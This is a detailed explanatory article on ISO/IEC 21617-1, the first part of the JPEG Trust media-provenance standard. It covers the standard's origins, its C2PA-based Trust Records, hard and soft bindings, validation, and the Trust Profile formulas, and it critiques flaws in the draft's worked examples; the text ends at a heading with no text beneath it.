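# ISO/IEC 21617-1: the core foundation of the JPEG Trust standard

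## The standard, its origin and the technical terms it uses

ISO/IEC 21617-1 is the first part of JPEG Trust, an international standard for recording where a digital media file came from and judging whether to rely on it. The Joint Photographic Experts Group (JPEG), the committee behind the JPEG image format, wrote it. JPEG is Working Group 1 of SC 29, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. ISO/IEC published the 55-page first edition on 28 January 2025.

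ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust — Part 1* (2025) covers authenticity, provenance (the record of a file's origin and the changes made to it) and integrity (freedom from corruption). People, cameras and editing programs annotate a file with statements over its life, in a way that lets a later reader tell whether anyone has tampered with those statements.

A second edition with a wider scope followed in August 2026. Its draft, also titled *Information technology — JPEG Trust — Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2025) and dated 8 August 2025, contains the full definitions and procedures. National standards bodies voted on this draft, so the published wording may differ in places.

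### From "Fake Media" to JPEG Trust

JPEG Trust grew out of work on misinformation. On its overview page, JPEG puts the worldwide cost of misleading media at more than US$500 billion a year, though it acknowledges that the cost is hard to estimate. The committee began with an exploration named JPEG Fake Media and held its first workshop on 15 December 2020, according to JPEG's list of project documents. A second workshop followed in March 2021. Three more in 2022 also covered non-fungible tokens, blockchain records of who owns a digital item.

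In April 2022 the committee issued requirements and a final call for proposals, inviting outsiders to submit technology that could meet them. It reported on the responses in October 2022 and again in January 2023. It sent Part 1 for publication at its meeting in Berlin from 6 to 11 October 2024.

The change of name fits the committee's approach. In the introductions to both editions, ISO/IEC describe alteration as a normal and lawful step in many production processes, and they call for a standard way to annotate files whatever the intent behind a change. A retouched advertisement and a forged news photograph may have been edited with the same program, but they differ in how someone presents them and in who relies on them for what.

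The design rests on a premise stated by ISO/IEC: "No single trust model can accommodate all the expressions of media asset trust." A court, a picture agency and a family sharing holiday photographs need different things from an image, so the committee left it to each community to write its own tests. Antonio Pinheiro states in *JPEG Column*, the committee's series of meeting reports, that JPEG Trust does not define trustworthiness. The glossary in the second-edition draft has an entry for "trustworthy" ("able to be relied on as being what it is asserted to be"), but it gives no threshold that a file could pass or fail.

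### Metadata, hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps

JPEG Trust relies on a handful of older techniques, most of which also protect online banking and software updates.

*Metadata* is information stored with a file, other than the picture or sound itself. For example, a phone may record the place, time and camera model in a photograph. ISO/IEC's second-edition draft uses a slightly narrower definition. It counts a colour profile as content, because software needs it to display the image properly, and limits "media asset metadata" to non-technical information such as location, creator or rights. Anyone with the right program can rewrite ordinary metadata without leaving a trace, which is why the other four techniques matter.

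A *cryptographic hash* is a short number of fixed length that a program computes from data of any size. SHA2-256, the method that ISO/IEC give as an example in the draft, always produces a hash of 256 bits. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical bit for bit. Saving a photograph again at a slightly different quality produces a completely different hash, even though a viewer may not notice the change.

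A hash alone is of little use against a forger, who can change the file and compute a new hash to match. A *digital signature* protects against this. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. Software uses the secret key to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a newspaper's picture desk signs the statement "taken in Leeds" and someone later changes "Leeds" to "Lyon", the check fails, and the forger cannot produce a valid new signature without the desk's secret key.

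The signature check shows only that the holder of a particular key signed, and a key is just a long number. A *certificate* is a small file that links the matching public key to a name. An issuer, usually a specialist company, signs the file to vouch that the key belongs to, say, Example News Ltd until 30 June 2027. A reader who has never dealt with Example News can then accept the name as far as they trust the issuer.

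Certificates expire, and issuers revoke them when someone steals a secret key, so the date of a signature matters. The signer's own clock is poor evidence of that date. A *timestamp* is a signed statement from a separate time service that certain data existed at a certain time. If such a service dates Example News's signature to 3 March 2027, a reader in 2030 can see that the certificate was still valid then. The timestamp does not date the photograph, which may be years older than the signature. In the draft, ISO/IEC recommend a timestamp with each signature but do not require one.

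### The chain from file to report

ISO/IEC's second-edition draft uses these techniques in one procedure. It starts with a *media asset*, which is a digital image, video, audio recording or text. The asset consists of its content, its metadata and sometimes a *Trust Record*, which holds signed statements about the asset's history. A program draws facts from these sources, for example that a signature is valid, that the location data point to Leeds, or that a detector of AI-generated images returned a high score. Each fact is a *Trust Indicator*, and the program gathers them into a structured file, the *Trust Indicator Set*. Separately, and possibly long before, a government, a media platform or an individual user has written a *Trust Profile*, a set of rules to apply to such files. Software evaluates the Trust Indicator Set against the profile and records the results in a *Trust Report*.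 A news agency's profile might check whether a camera produced the image and whether one of the agency's own photographers signed it. An advertising firm's profile might check only usage rights and give the opposite result for the same Trust Indicator Set. The software can then add the report to the Trust Record as a further signed statement.

### What comes from C2PA and what JPEG added

Most of the Trust Record's format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes a specification for signed provenance records, known to the public as Content Credentials. Pinheiro describes JPEG Trust as building on this specification and extending it. Of the 46 definitions in the second-edition draft, eleven carry a note crediting the C2PA specification, including those of "assertion" (a statement about a media asset) and "claim" (the signed list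 that ties a set of assertions together). The outer container of every Trust Record also has the label "c2pa".

The borrowing also ran the other way, since that container follows an earlier JPEG standard, the JPEG universal metadata box format (JUMBF), which stores labelled boxes of data inside a file. Both specifications use the same kinds of hash and signature, so developers can check either sort of record with common tools. In an annex on the relationship, ISO/IEC treat the boxes that C2PA specifies as JPEG Trust boxes too, unless the text provides otherwise, and match up the terms that differ:

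| JPEG Trust | C2PA specification | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| media asset | asset | the image, video, audio recording or text |
| media asset content | digital content | the pixels, sound or words, with whatever software needs to render them |
| media asset provenance | provenance | the asset's recorded history |
| Trust Manifest | C2PA Manifest | one package of assertions, a claim and its signature |
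| Trust Declaration | the first C2PA Manifest in a C2PA Manifest Store | the package made when the asset is created |
| Trust Record | C2PA Manifest Store | all the packages belonging to one asset |

The match in the fifth row is loose. Any C2PA record has a first manifest, but JPEG gave the Trust Declaration its own box type and restricted its contents to the required assertions. ISO/IEC list this as one of two differences and describe it as compatible with the C2PA specification. The other difference is a set of rules for embedding records in additional JPEG formats, including JPEG 2000, an image format that cinemas use. C2PA gives instructions for file types that JPEG does not focus on, such as audio and documents.

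The annex's table of terms has no counterparts for Trust Indicator Sets, Trust Profiles and Trust Reports, which are arguably JPEG's largest addition, and none of their definitions is attributed to C2PA. With them, JPEG went beyond the format of the record and standardised how to assess the facts in it against a user's own criteria.

### How the second edition differs from the first

The second-edition draft appears to have renamed the first edition's "Trust Credential" the "Trust Indicator Set", which can confuse anyone reading both editions. The first edition has a long clause on the Trust Credential, but the term is missing from the draft's glossary. The two terms occupy the same place in their respective contents lists, between Trust Indicators and Trust Profiles. The first edition's subheadings also divide the Trust Credential by source (content, manifests, claim signature, metadata),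 much as an annex to the draft divides the Trust Indicator Set. ISO/IEC do not mention a renaming in the draft's list of changes, where they write only that they "updated and extended" the specifications for indicators, profiles and reports.

The treatment of identity changed more deeply. The first edition has a separate clause on identifying the people and devices involved, built around Verifiable Credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format for signed statements about a person or organisation. The second-edition draft removes that clause and covers identity under intellectual property. The suggested tool is an identity assertion designed by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which lets a named person sign for their part in a work independently of the software that made the record. The W3C format still appears in the draft, where one of the CAWG examples is a Verifiable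 Credential. ISO/IEC also allow other kinds of identity assertion.

Much of the new text covers rights and attribution. The first edition had a few pages on intellectual property information, but the second brings rights and attribution into the formal scope. According to JPEG (2026), the attribution statements use Dublin Core, a widely used list of fifteen descriptive fields such as creator, title and date, and the rights declarations use the Open Digital Rights Language, a W3C vocabulary for permissions and duties. The draft also has sections on timestamps and on content hashes, which tolerate small changes to a file. Neither subject has a heading in the first edition.

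Two further differences matter to developers. JPEG (2025) announced that the new edition would follow version 2.1 of the C2PA specification, and the August 2025 draft cites that version. In the foreword to the first edition, ISO and IEC stated that they had received notice of patents an implementer might need. In the draft's foreword, they state that they have received no such notice, though this may just be template wording.

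### Which edition is in force

The second edition is the current one, although JPEG's statements about it conflict. The committee approved the draft for balloting at its meeting in June and July 2025 and expected to finish by the end of that year. The vote closed on 30 December 2025, and on 17 February 2026 ISO/IEC moved the project to stage 50.00, where the final text awaits formal approval. In June 2026 JPEG wrote that the edition had recently come out. A month later Pinheiro reported that it was complete and "progressing towards publication", and JPEG's online work plan listed it at stage 50.00, under "Under development".

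The June announcement was evidently premature. The Slovak retailer Normservis gives 26 August 2026 as the issue date of the second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), and lists it at 73 pages with the wider scope. A Czech retailer now marks ISO/IEC's 2025 edition as no longer valid, which is consistent with its replacement.

ISO seems to have made the older edition free. Its ISO/IEC catalogue entry lists a price of CHF 0, while an earlier copy of the entry listed CHF 199. The zero probably doesn't stand for a missing price, because the same catalogue lists a normal price, CHF 227, for another JPEG standard of that year, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system — Part 1* (2025).

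### The other parts and the first deployments

Three more parts are in development. Part 2, on Trust Profiles and Trust Reports, supplies ready-made profiles for various situations. It had a first committee draft in October 2025 (JPEG, 2025) and had reached the final draft stage by July 2026. Part 3 covers watermarking, which hides a signal in the image or sound itself. JPEG (2026) intends it for labelling AI-generated media, managing rights and tracing sources. Part 4, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust — Part 4*, consists of reference software and test data. In July 2026 Parts 3 and 4 were both at the Draft International Standard stage, and Pinheiro reported that the committee was considering restructuring the whole series to separate the core framework, provenance and rights, watermarking, and detection more clearly.

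There is little evidence of actual use. JPEG (2026) scheduled two talks on working systems for the first JPEG Trust Summit, at the Alan Turing Institute in London on 12 and 13 November 2026. Deepayan Bhowmik of Newcastle University and Philippe Rixhon, a co-chair of the JPEG Trust group, were to present "a first deployment", and Frederik Temmermans, another co-chair, was to illustrate a talk on user interfaces with "a second deployment". The programme does not name the organisation behind either system, and all three speakers were on the summit's organising committee. Speakers from the Belga News Agency, the Press Association and Airbus Defence and Space were also scheduled, but their sessions covered why trust in images matters to their fields, and the programme does not indicate that any of these organisations has adopted the standard.

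## The Trust Record: signed statements and how they are bound to a media file

### From assertion to Trust Record

The smallest unit of a JPEG Trust record is the *assertion*, a labelled statement that a person, device or program makes about a media asset. "A camera captured this image at 09:00" could be one assertion and "anyone may reprint it for €5" another. The label identifies the type of statement, such as "c2pa.actions.v2" for a list of edits or "jpt.rights" for usage rights. The *assertion store* holds all the assertions from one stage of the file's life.

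The program that writes the record, known as the *claim generator*, computes a hash of each assertion and lists the hashes in a *claim*, along with each assertion's address in the record. The C2PA specification, which ISO/IEC follow here, divides the list into "created" assertions, which come from the claim generator itself, and "gathered" assertions, which come from other components, such as a location that a camera received from a phone. The claim generator then signs the claim. This *claim signature* covers only the claim, but it also protects the assertions, because a changed assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and correcting that hash breaks the signature.

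A *Trust Manifest* consists of an assertion store, a claim and a claim signature. After an edit, the editing program adds a new manifest to the Trust Record and normally keeps the old ones. Validation starts with the newest, called the *active manifest*. These details come from the second-edition draft and version 2.1 of the C2PA specification. The first edition uses the same headings for the Trust Record, Trust Manifest and Trust Declaration, so its basic structure is probably the same.

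### JUMBF and the "c2pa" label

JUMBF, the JPEG container format that holds the record, is organized much like nested folders. Each container, or *superbox*, starts with a short description of its type and label, followed by either data or more superboxes. A program can refer to any item by its path. For example, "self#jumbf=c2pa.assertions/jpt.rights" refers to the rights assertion in the same manifest. ISO/IEC cite these addresses in the draft as one reason for choosing JUMBF. JUMBF can also hold several data formats side by side, and it makes clear which bytes of an item to hash.

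The outermost superbox has a "c2pa" label and a type number that begins with the bytes 63 32 70 61, which encode the same four characters. C2PA specifies an identical label and number for its own records, so C2PA software can find a JPEG Trust record even if it was not designed for JPEG Trust. Both bodies also instruct programs to skip any box whose type they do not recognise, so developers can add new box types without breaking older software.

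### The Trust Declaration

A program may write a *Trust Declaration* only when the asset is created. Under the draft, the declaration contains just two assertions. One is a hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file. The other is an actions assertion with a single "created" action, which gives the time of creation and the *digital source type*. The source type indicates whether the asset came from a camera, a software tool, a human or generative AI, using a term from a list published by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The value is "digitalCapture" for a camera photograph and "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for an image that an AI system generated from scratch. Another value covers AI images that incorporate existing pictures.

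An ordinary Trust Manifest can contain many other assertions. A camera maker who also wants to record the location has to put it in a separate manifest, and a user who needs the location can write a Trust Profile that checks for it.

Version 2.1 of the C2PA specification requires programs to accept the Trust Declaration's box type as an ordinary manifest but forbids them to write it. A camera that produces a Trust Declaration therefore departs from the specification. ISO/IEC describes the Trust Declaration as compatible with C2PA, but this seems to hold only for reading.

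### One photograph from camera to website

Suppose a photographer for Example News takes a picture in Leeds. The camera writes and signs a Trust Declaration with the time, the source type "digitalCapture" and a hash of the file. It then adds a second manifest with the location and exposure settings. ISO/IEC's draft divides the information this way in its example of a camera photograph. In a similar example in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the camera puts everything into a single manifest, including details of the camera and a thumbnail.

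A newspaper editor crops a passer-by out of the photo. This changes the file's bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches and the editing program has to write a new manifest. The new manifest contains a new hash, a "c2pa.cropped" action and an *ingredient assertion*, which links to the camera's latest manifest. The link has the value "parentOf", which C2PA uses when someone opens one asset, modifies it and saves it as another. The program copies the camera's manifests into the new record and signs the new manifest with the newspaper's key.

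Someone who has only the cropped picture can check the camera's signatures but not the camera's hash, so they have to trust the newspaper that cropping was the only change. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues, 2025) identifies this reliance on an honest editor as a limitation of both C2PA and JPEG Trust. It proposes that the camera sign each block of pixels separately. Whoever crops the image could then combine the signatures of the remaining blocks into one short signature, without a secret key. The camera's own signature would remain valid after a crop along block edges, but not after any other edit.

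Before publication, the newspaper adds its licence terms. The pixels stay the same, so its software can write an *update manifest*, which adds statements about unchanged content. An update manifest links back to the previous manifest and has no hard binding of its own, since the hash from the crop still applies. C2PA allows only four actions in an update manifest: editing metadata, opening the file, publishing it and redacting an assertion. If the website also shrinks the picture, the newspaper needs another full manifest with a new hash.

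The draft is inconsistent about hard bindings. It requires one in every Trust Manifest, but it also recommends using update manifests to add Trust Reports, and C2PA forbids hard bindings in update manifests. The published second edition may have resolved this.

C2PA recommends creating a manifest for each significant event, such as creation or export from an editing tool, rather than for every edit, because signing takes time and a record with fewer manifests is easier to validate. Thirty adjustments in one session can appear as thirty actions in a single manifest.

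### What the assertions can record

The actions assertion is the main record of an asset's history. Each action has a type, such as cropping, resizing or filtering, and can include the time and the software involved. The editor can also add a reason in free text and mark a *region of interest*, which is an area of the picture or a stretch of time in a video. For example, an editor who blurs a child's face can draw a box around it and explain that the blur protects the child's identity, which is more useful to a reader than "filtered" alone.

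Capture metadata can include the camera model, lens, exposure and coordinates. A camera normally stores these in Exif, the usual metadata format for photographs. If they are copied into a metadata assertion, the claim signature covers them, but it does not ensure that they are accurate or even consistent. In the draft's camera example, the "created" action is dated 11 February 2023, the date in the metadata is 31 August 2022, and the GPS timestamp is from 22 September 2019. ISO/IEC presumably assembled the example from unrelated fragments, but the signing process would not prevent a real camera from producing the same mismatch.

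In the identity assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), exactly one person or organisation signs a list of assertions that must include the hard binding. Without the hard binding, someone could copy a photographer's signed name onto a different picture. The signer can also state a role, such as creator, publisher or contributor.

Rights assertions use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). One example in the draft requires a person to pay an organisation €5.00. Another splits the payment, with 75% going to the photographer and 25% to the editor. Because licence terms often change after publication, ISO/IEC recommend linking to them at a web address instead of writing them into the file.

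A separate CAWG assertion covers AI training and data mining. The rights holder can mark each use as allowed, not allowed or constrained. In the draft's example, AI training in general is allowed, generative AI training is not, and data mining requires the rights holder's permission. The entry for a constrained use can point to the ODRL terms in the same manifest. These entries state permissions but do not prevent a company from training on the file. ISO/IEC also want the creators of AI-generated images to be able to declare whether the model was trained only on copyright-free or licensed material, but they do not specify an assertion for this.

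### Extent of modification

JPEG added its own assertion, "jpt.mod-extent", for measuring how much an asset differs from a reference version. It appears in both editions. The draft names two measures, root mean square error (RMSE) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), and allows others. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels across the whole image. For an 8-bit greyscale image, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the PSNR in decibels (dB) is 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ RMSE). A higher PSNR means the two images are more alike.

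One edit to a 1000 by 1000 pixel image changes each pixel in a 50 by 50 patch by 100 levels, enough to remove a small object or alter a face. Another edit brightens the whole image by 10 levels.

| Edit | Pixels changed | Mean squared error | RMSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 patch, 100 levels | 2,500 | 2,500 × 100² ÷ 1,000,000 = 25 | 5 | about 34 dB |
| Whole image, 10 levels | 1,000,000 | 10² = 100 | 10 | about 28 dB |

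The patch scores as the smaller modification on both measures, although it is much more likely to change what the picture means. Both measures average over the whole image, so a large change in a small area barely affects the score. They also compare images pixel by pixel, so they can't be applied directly to a crop, which differs in size from the original.

The format of the assertion adds to the difficulty. Its three fields are the name of the measure, the score, and a yes-or-no value for whether a measure exists. All are optional, and none identifies the reference version. An assertion with only a score of 34 could therefore comply with the draft, but a reader would learn very little from it. An action with a region of interest is probably more useful for judging whether an edit matters, because it shows the reader where to look.

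### Hard bindings

A hard binding uses a hash to tie a manifest to the exact bytes of a file. When the Trust Record is embedded in that file, the hash cannot cover every byte, because the record contains the hash, and writing it into the file would change the bytes it was supposed to match. The hash also cannot cover the claim signature, which the signer can compute only after the hash is in place.

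The hard binding uses a hash of the file that leaves out the bytes holding the record. In the draft's camera example, it excludes 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960, counting from zero. A program therefore computes a single hash over bytes 0 to 9,959 and everything from byte 14,173 to the end of the file.

The program needs the size of the gap before it can compute the hash, but the signature's exact size is unknown until after signing. In the procedure C2PA describes, the program first places a record with blank spaces in the file and reserves room for the signature, with 25 kilobytes as the recommended starting size. It then fills in the position and length of the gap, hashes the rest of the file and completes the claim. Finally, it signs the claim and writes the signature into the reserved space.

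The claim signature and the hashes in the claim still protect the excluded bytes, except for any padding left in the blank spaces. Someone could change the padding without causing an error, so C2PA requires claim generators to ensure that such a change cannot affect how software interprets the file. It also advises using a single gap where possible, to make it harder for an attacker to insert data.

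C2PA does not require signers to include ordinary metadata outside the Trust Record in a byte-range hash, but notes that omitting it is a security concern. A photograph with a valid hard binding could then have a false location in its Exif data, so C2PA recommends copying such values into a signed assertion. For formats such as JPEG and PNG, C2PA prefers a second method, which hashes named sections of the file instead of byte ranges. ISO/IEC 21617-1 allows either method.

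### Soft bindings and content hashes

Converting a JPEG file to PNG changes nearly every byte, so the hard binding fails even if the picture looks the same. A *soft binding* can still match the two versions. It is either a fingerprint computed from the visible or audible content or an invisible watermark hidden in it. The main use of a soft binding is to find the right record for a file that has lost its own.

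A *content hash* should stay similar when the content looks or sounds similar, for instance after resizing, compression or a slight colour adjustment. ISO/IEC chose the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which ISO 24138 defines for text, images, audio and video. ISO/IEC 21617-1 suggests storing the code in a new assertion but does not give that assertion a label or a format, so two developers could store it in incompatible ways.

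This tolerance makes a match less certain. Someone has to decide how similar two codes must be to match, and a loose threshold will confuse different pictures while a strict one will miss genuine copies. A small but important edit, such as the altered patch of 50 by 50 pixels, might also leave the code almost unchanged. A match is better evidence that two files show the same picture than that nobody has altered it, although ISO/IEC describe soft bindings as a way to verify integrity despite changed bits. C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

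### Storing the record

In an ordinary JPEG file, the record goes into APP11 segments, which the format reserves for additional data. A segment can hold no more than 64 kilobytes, so a large record needs several. ISO/IEC require these to be in order and next to one another, although the JPEG format allows them to be scattered. Newer formats, including JPEG 2000, JPEG XS and JPEG XL, have their own boxes, and the record goes into one of these. A JPEG XL file can also be a bare *codestream*, which is compressed image data without any boxes, so it cannot carry a record.

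The record can also be stored in a separate file or on a server, as an *external manifest*. This suits plain text files, which have no place to embed it, and very small files, where the record might be larger than the content. An archive can use one to document an old photograph without altering the file. If the asset has metadata in XMP, a common format, ISO/IEC recommend putting the record's address there so that software can find it.

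### Validation

A program called a validator first checks that the active manifest's claim signature matches the claim. It then checks the timestamp and any information about whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Under C2PA's rules, a manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires, so a camera that signs offline needs to get a timestamp later. The draft provides a time-stamp manifest for this, but C2PA had replaced that type with update manifests in version 2.2, in May 2025, three months before the date of the draft. Developers may therefore encounter both methods.

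If the signature is valid, the validator hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim. To check the hard binding, it must also hash the file itself. Changing a single pixel leaves the hard binding assertion intact, but the file no longer matches the hash stored in that assertion. If any assertion is invalid, ISO/IEC 21617-1 treats the whole manifest as invalid. A false entry added to the licence terms after signing would therefore also invalidate an accurate record of the camera and location.

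C2PA adds a check on the asset's ingredients, which in the Leeds example means checking the camera's manifests. The draft's short description of validation does not mention this step, though the draft refers to "the standard validation process" and elsewhere advises each signer to check the earlier records before adding a new one.

The last item is the certificate, which gives the signer's name and the issuer. A forger can remove the newspaper's manifest, write a new one with false assertions and sign it with their own key. Every hash will match and the signature will be valid, so only the name and issuer will differ. Whether that matters depends on whom the user trusts. ISO/IEC 21617-1 therefore separates trust in the signer from the integrity checks and recommends passing the certificate's details on for a Trust Profile to assess.

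## Trust Indicators, Trust Profiles and Trust Reports

A certificate issuer's name is an example of a *Trust Indicator*. A rule such as "accept only pictures that Example News signed" belongs in a *Trust Profile*, and the result, such as "accepted", goes in a *Trust Report*.

The second-edition draft contains the formats and several worked examples. The input file is still named "camera_credential.json" in a comment in the draft's camera profile, which supports the view that the Trust Indicator Set is the first edition's "Trust Credential" under a new name.

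### The Trust Indicator Set

No particular indicator is compulsory, although some, such as the result of checking the hard binding, will normally be present because they come from required assertions. Anyone can define new indicators. In one of the draft's examples, a program has recorded an image's width and height and a 0.95 probability that AI generated it. ISO/IEC do not define what such a probability means or how accurate the detector must be, so scores from two detectors may not be comparable.

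The draft recommends storing the set as JSON-LD. JSON is a text format that pairs names with values, such as "width" with 612. JSON-LD adds a "@context" entry that links each name to a web address, so two organisations can both use the name "width" without confusion. The main fields are:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| content | facts drawn from the picture, sound or text, such as a detector's score |
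| metadata | ordinary metadata, such as the camera model |
| declaration | facts from the Trust Declaration, if there is one |
| manifests | a list with one entry for each other Trust Manifest |
| asset_info | the file's hash and, optionally, its address |

The same kind of fact, such as a city, can appear under "metadata", where it may be unsigned text, or under "manifests", where a claim signature protects it. Anyone writing a rule about location therefore has to choose which of the two to test.

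Each manifest's entry also includes status codes for its signature, its assertions, and any check of the certificate against a list of trusted issuers. Only the active manifest has a code for the content itself, because older hard bindings may refer to earlier versions of the file.

If a file has no Trust Record, the "manifests" list is empty and there is no "declaration" field. Under the standard, this absence is also an indicator. A picture agency could use it to send every file without a record to a human editor.

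### How a Trust Profile works

A Trust Profile is a file in YAML, a text format that is fairly easy to read and edit. It starts with the profile's name, issuer, date and version, followed by one or more sections of statements. Some statements only add text to the report, such as a heading. The others have an identifier, a formula and a text that explains the result, often with one wording for "true" and another for "false". The author can supply each text in several languages.

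The formulas follow Adobe's *json-formula specification 2.0.0*, which combines JSON lookups with spreadsheet-style functions. For example, `content.'myimg:width' >= 600` tests whether an image is at least 600 pixels wide. A formula can also return a number or text. The software adds each result to the Trust Indicator Set under "profile", where later formulas can use it.

ISO/IEC reserve identifiers for four overall results, all of them optional:

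- compliance, which is true or false
- a score from 0 to 1
- a short label
- a summary in words

Part 1 does not specify how to calculate the score, so the same score can mean different things under different profiles. One profile might give equal weight to five checks, so that a file passing four of them scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Another might give 0.8 for a valid signature and 0.2 for a location, so that a file with a valid signature but no location also scores 0.8.

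The draft also spells these identifiers inconsistently. Its table has "jpt:profile_score", with a colon, but its sample report has "jpt.profile_score", with a full stop. Software that searches for one spelling will miss the other.

### Producing and storing a report

The draft divides the work between an extraction program, which turns the media asset into a Trust Indicator Set, and a verification program, which tests that set against the profile and writes the report. JPEG lists an open-source tool for each, called "indicator-extractor" and "profile-evaluator" respectively. Both run from the command line in Node.js, a common environment for JavaScript programs, and have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

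The report repeats the profile's name, issuer, date and version. For each formula, it contains the resulting value and the matching text. The draft does not require the report to include the file's hash or the date of the evaluation, and the only date in the draft's sample reports is the profile's own. A report sent separately from the file may therefore not show which file it concerns. A profile can avoid this by including a statement that copies the hash from "asset_info".

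A publisher can instead put the report into an update manifest in the asset's Trust Record, as an assertion with the label "jpt.report". The claim generator signs the new manifest, so later readers can see who vouched for the report. They can still apply a different profile to the same asset.

### The camera example

ISO/IEC illustrate the whole process with a photograph from "Joe's Camera App". The Trust Declaration gives the creation time and identifies the image as a camera capture. A second manifest gives the creator as Julie Smith, the city as "Beijing, China" and the coordinates as 39.92° N, 116.40° E. All the signature and hash checks succeed.

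The "Experimental Camera Profile" applies four tests to these indicators:

| Test | Data in the example | Result | Text in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file matches its hard binding | a code for a match | true | "This content has not been modified" |
| There is a "declaration" field but no "manifest" field | "declaration" and "manifests" | true | "No modifications took place after it was created" |
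| Latitude is between 20 and 50, longitude between 80 and 120 | 39.92 and 116.40 | true | "The GPS information shows that the image was taken inside of China" |
| The city contains "China" | "Beijing, China" | true | "The city is in China" |

The second result depends on a missing "s" in the formula `contains(keys(@), "declaration") && !contains(keys(@), "manifest")`, where `keys(@)` is the list of field names and `!` means "not". Adobe specifies that a search of a list must find an exact match, so "manifest" does not match the field name "manifests". Any asset with a Trust Declaration therefore passes, however many edits its later manifests record.

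Suppose a camera writes only a Trust Declaration, and an editor then retouches the picture and adds a signed manifest. The new hard binding matches the retouched file, so the first test is also true. The report would then contain two statements that nobody had modified the picture, although the editor had recorded the change.

Adding the missing "s" would not fix the formula, because a Trust Indicator Set for a file without manifests still has a "manifests" field with an empty list. The formula needs to count the entries. Even a correct count would be a poor test for editing. In the camera example, the extra manifest only adds metadata, and a publisher who added a Trust Report would also increase the count. Searching the recorded actions for edits would be better. The draft has a fragment that does this for cropping, resizing and rotation, but its formula lacks a full stop and is not valid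 json-formula.

The location test is a rough rectangle. It excludes Shanghai (31.2° N, 121.5° E), because its longitude is above 120°, but includes Hanoi, Vietnam (21.0° N, 105.9° E). ISO/IEC describe the rule as "approximate" in a field of the profile that the software leaves out of the report, so the reader sees only an unqualified statement of what the GPS information "shows".

The format of the coordinates matters too. The camera example uses decimal numbers, but another example in the draft gives a latitude in degrees and minutes, "39,21.102N". The software cannot convert this to a number, so the comparison is false and the report would place even a photograph from Beijing outside China.

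Two further problems could affect real software. The profile reads the hard-binding result from the "content_status" field inside the claim, but the draft's instructions put it in a separate "status" object. A developer who follows the instructions will produce data that the example profile cannot read. The profile also treats the first entry in "manifests" as the active manifest, but the draft requires the list to keep the order of the Trust Record, and in C2PA's format the active manifest comes last. With two or more entries, the formula would read an older manifest that has no result for the content, and the report would describe an intact file as modified.

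These faults in the draft's examples do not undermine the procedure. ISO/IEC may have corrected them in the published second edition. A developer who copied a formula from the draft should still test it on files with no record, one manifest and several manifests.

### Missing information

Json-formula has no separate result for "unknown". A missing field has the value "null", which counts as 0 in a greater-than or less-than comparison and as empty text in a text search. Null never equals a text value, such as a status code.

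If a website removed the Trust Record from the Beijing photograph, the camera profile would produce these results:

| Test | What happens | Text in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hard binding | null does not equal the code for a match | "This content has been modified" |
| Declaration only | there is no "declaration" field | "This media asset was modified after creation, but with full provenance" |
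| Coordinates | 0 is not greater than 20 | "The GPS information shows that the image was taken outside of China" |
| City | empty text does not contain "China" | "The city is not in China" |

All four texts are unsupported, and the second describes the file as having "full provenance" when it has none. The formulas correctly detected that the required data was missing, but the wording wrongly treats a lack of evidence as evidence of the opposite.

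Missing data can also produce a false pass. Suppose a newsroom accepts images if an AI detector's score is below 0.5. If nobody has run the detector, the missing score counts as 0 and the image passes. The profile can prevent this by first using `hasProperty` to check that a score exists. The function `if` can then return "low", "high" or "not tested", so that the report distinguishes an untested image from one that failed.

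### The generative AI example

The draft's generative AI profile tests whether the first action in the Trust Declaration has a source type containing "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". If it does, as in the accompanying example, the report contains the text "This media asset was produced by generative AI". Otherwise, the text is "This media asset was not produced by generative AI".

The formula only tests whether the Trust Declaration contains an AI label, so the negative text is much broader than the test supports. An AI-generated image with no Trust Record would receive this text, as would one whose maker falsely labelled it as a camera photograph. "The Trust Declaration has no AI label" would be accurate in both cases.

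An honestly labelled image can still fail the test. C2PA version 2.1 forbids programs from writing the Trust Declaration's box type, so an AI image generator that follows C2PA puts the label in an ordinary manifest. An extractor that follows the draft lists that manifest under "manifests", which the formula does not search.

ISO/IEC also intend the formula to cover images that combine AI-generated and existing material, but the draft spells their source type "compositedWithtrainedAlgorithmicMedia". The IPTC's list spells it "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", with a capital T, and the search is case-sensitive. An image with the correct IPTC label would therefore be reported as not made by AI.

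This profile also shows that "compliance" means little unless the reader knows the profile's rules. An asset complies if it has the AI label and passes the faulty "no modifications" test, so an ordinary camera photograph does not comply, but that is no reason to distrust it.

### Testing the signer's certificate

Another of the draft's profiles checks certificates, accepting two issuers, one of them called "Alice's Trust Services", and rejecting test certificates. As in the camera example, the field names do not match, since the sample data uses "claimSignature" and the formulas use "signature".

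Even with matching names, the report would contradict itself. For a genuine certificate from Alice's Trust Services, the check for test certificates returns false, so the report would say "The issuer is not trusted". The next statement would describe the same issuer as trusted.

The profile also compares the certificate's expiry date with today's date, so the report would label an expired certificate "no longer valid" even if a timestamp proved that the signer signed before the certificate expired. The formulas compare only the issuer's name, and a forger can put any name in a home-made certificate. A safer rule would use the status code from a check against a list of trusted issuers. The draft provides for this code, but the profile does not use it.

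### Why users write their own profiles

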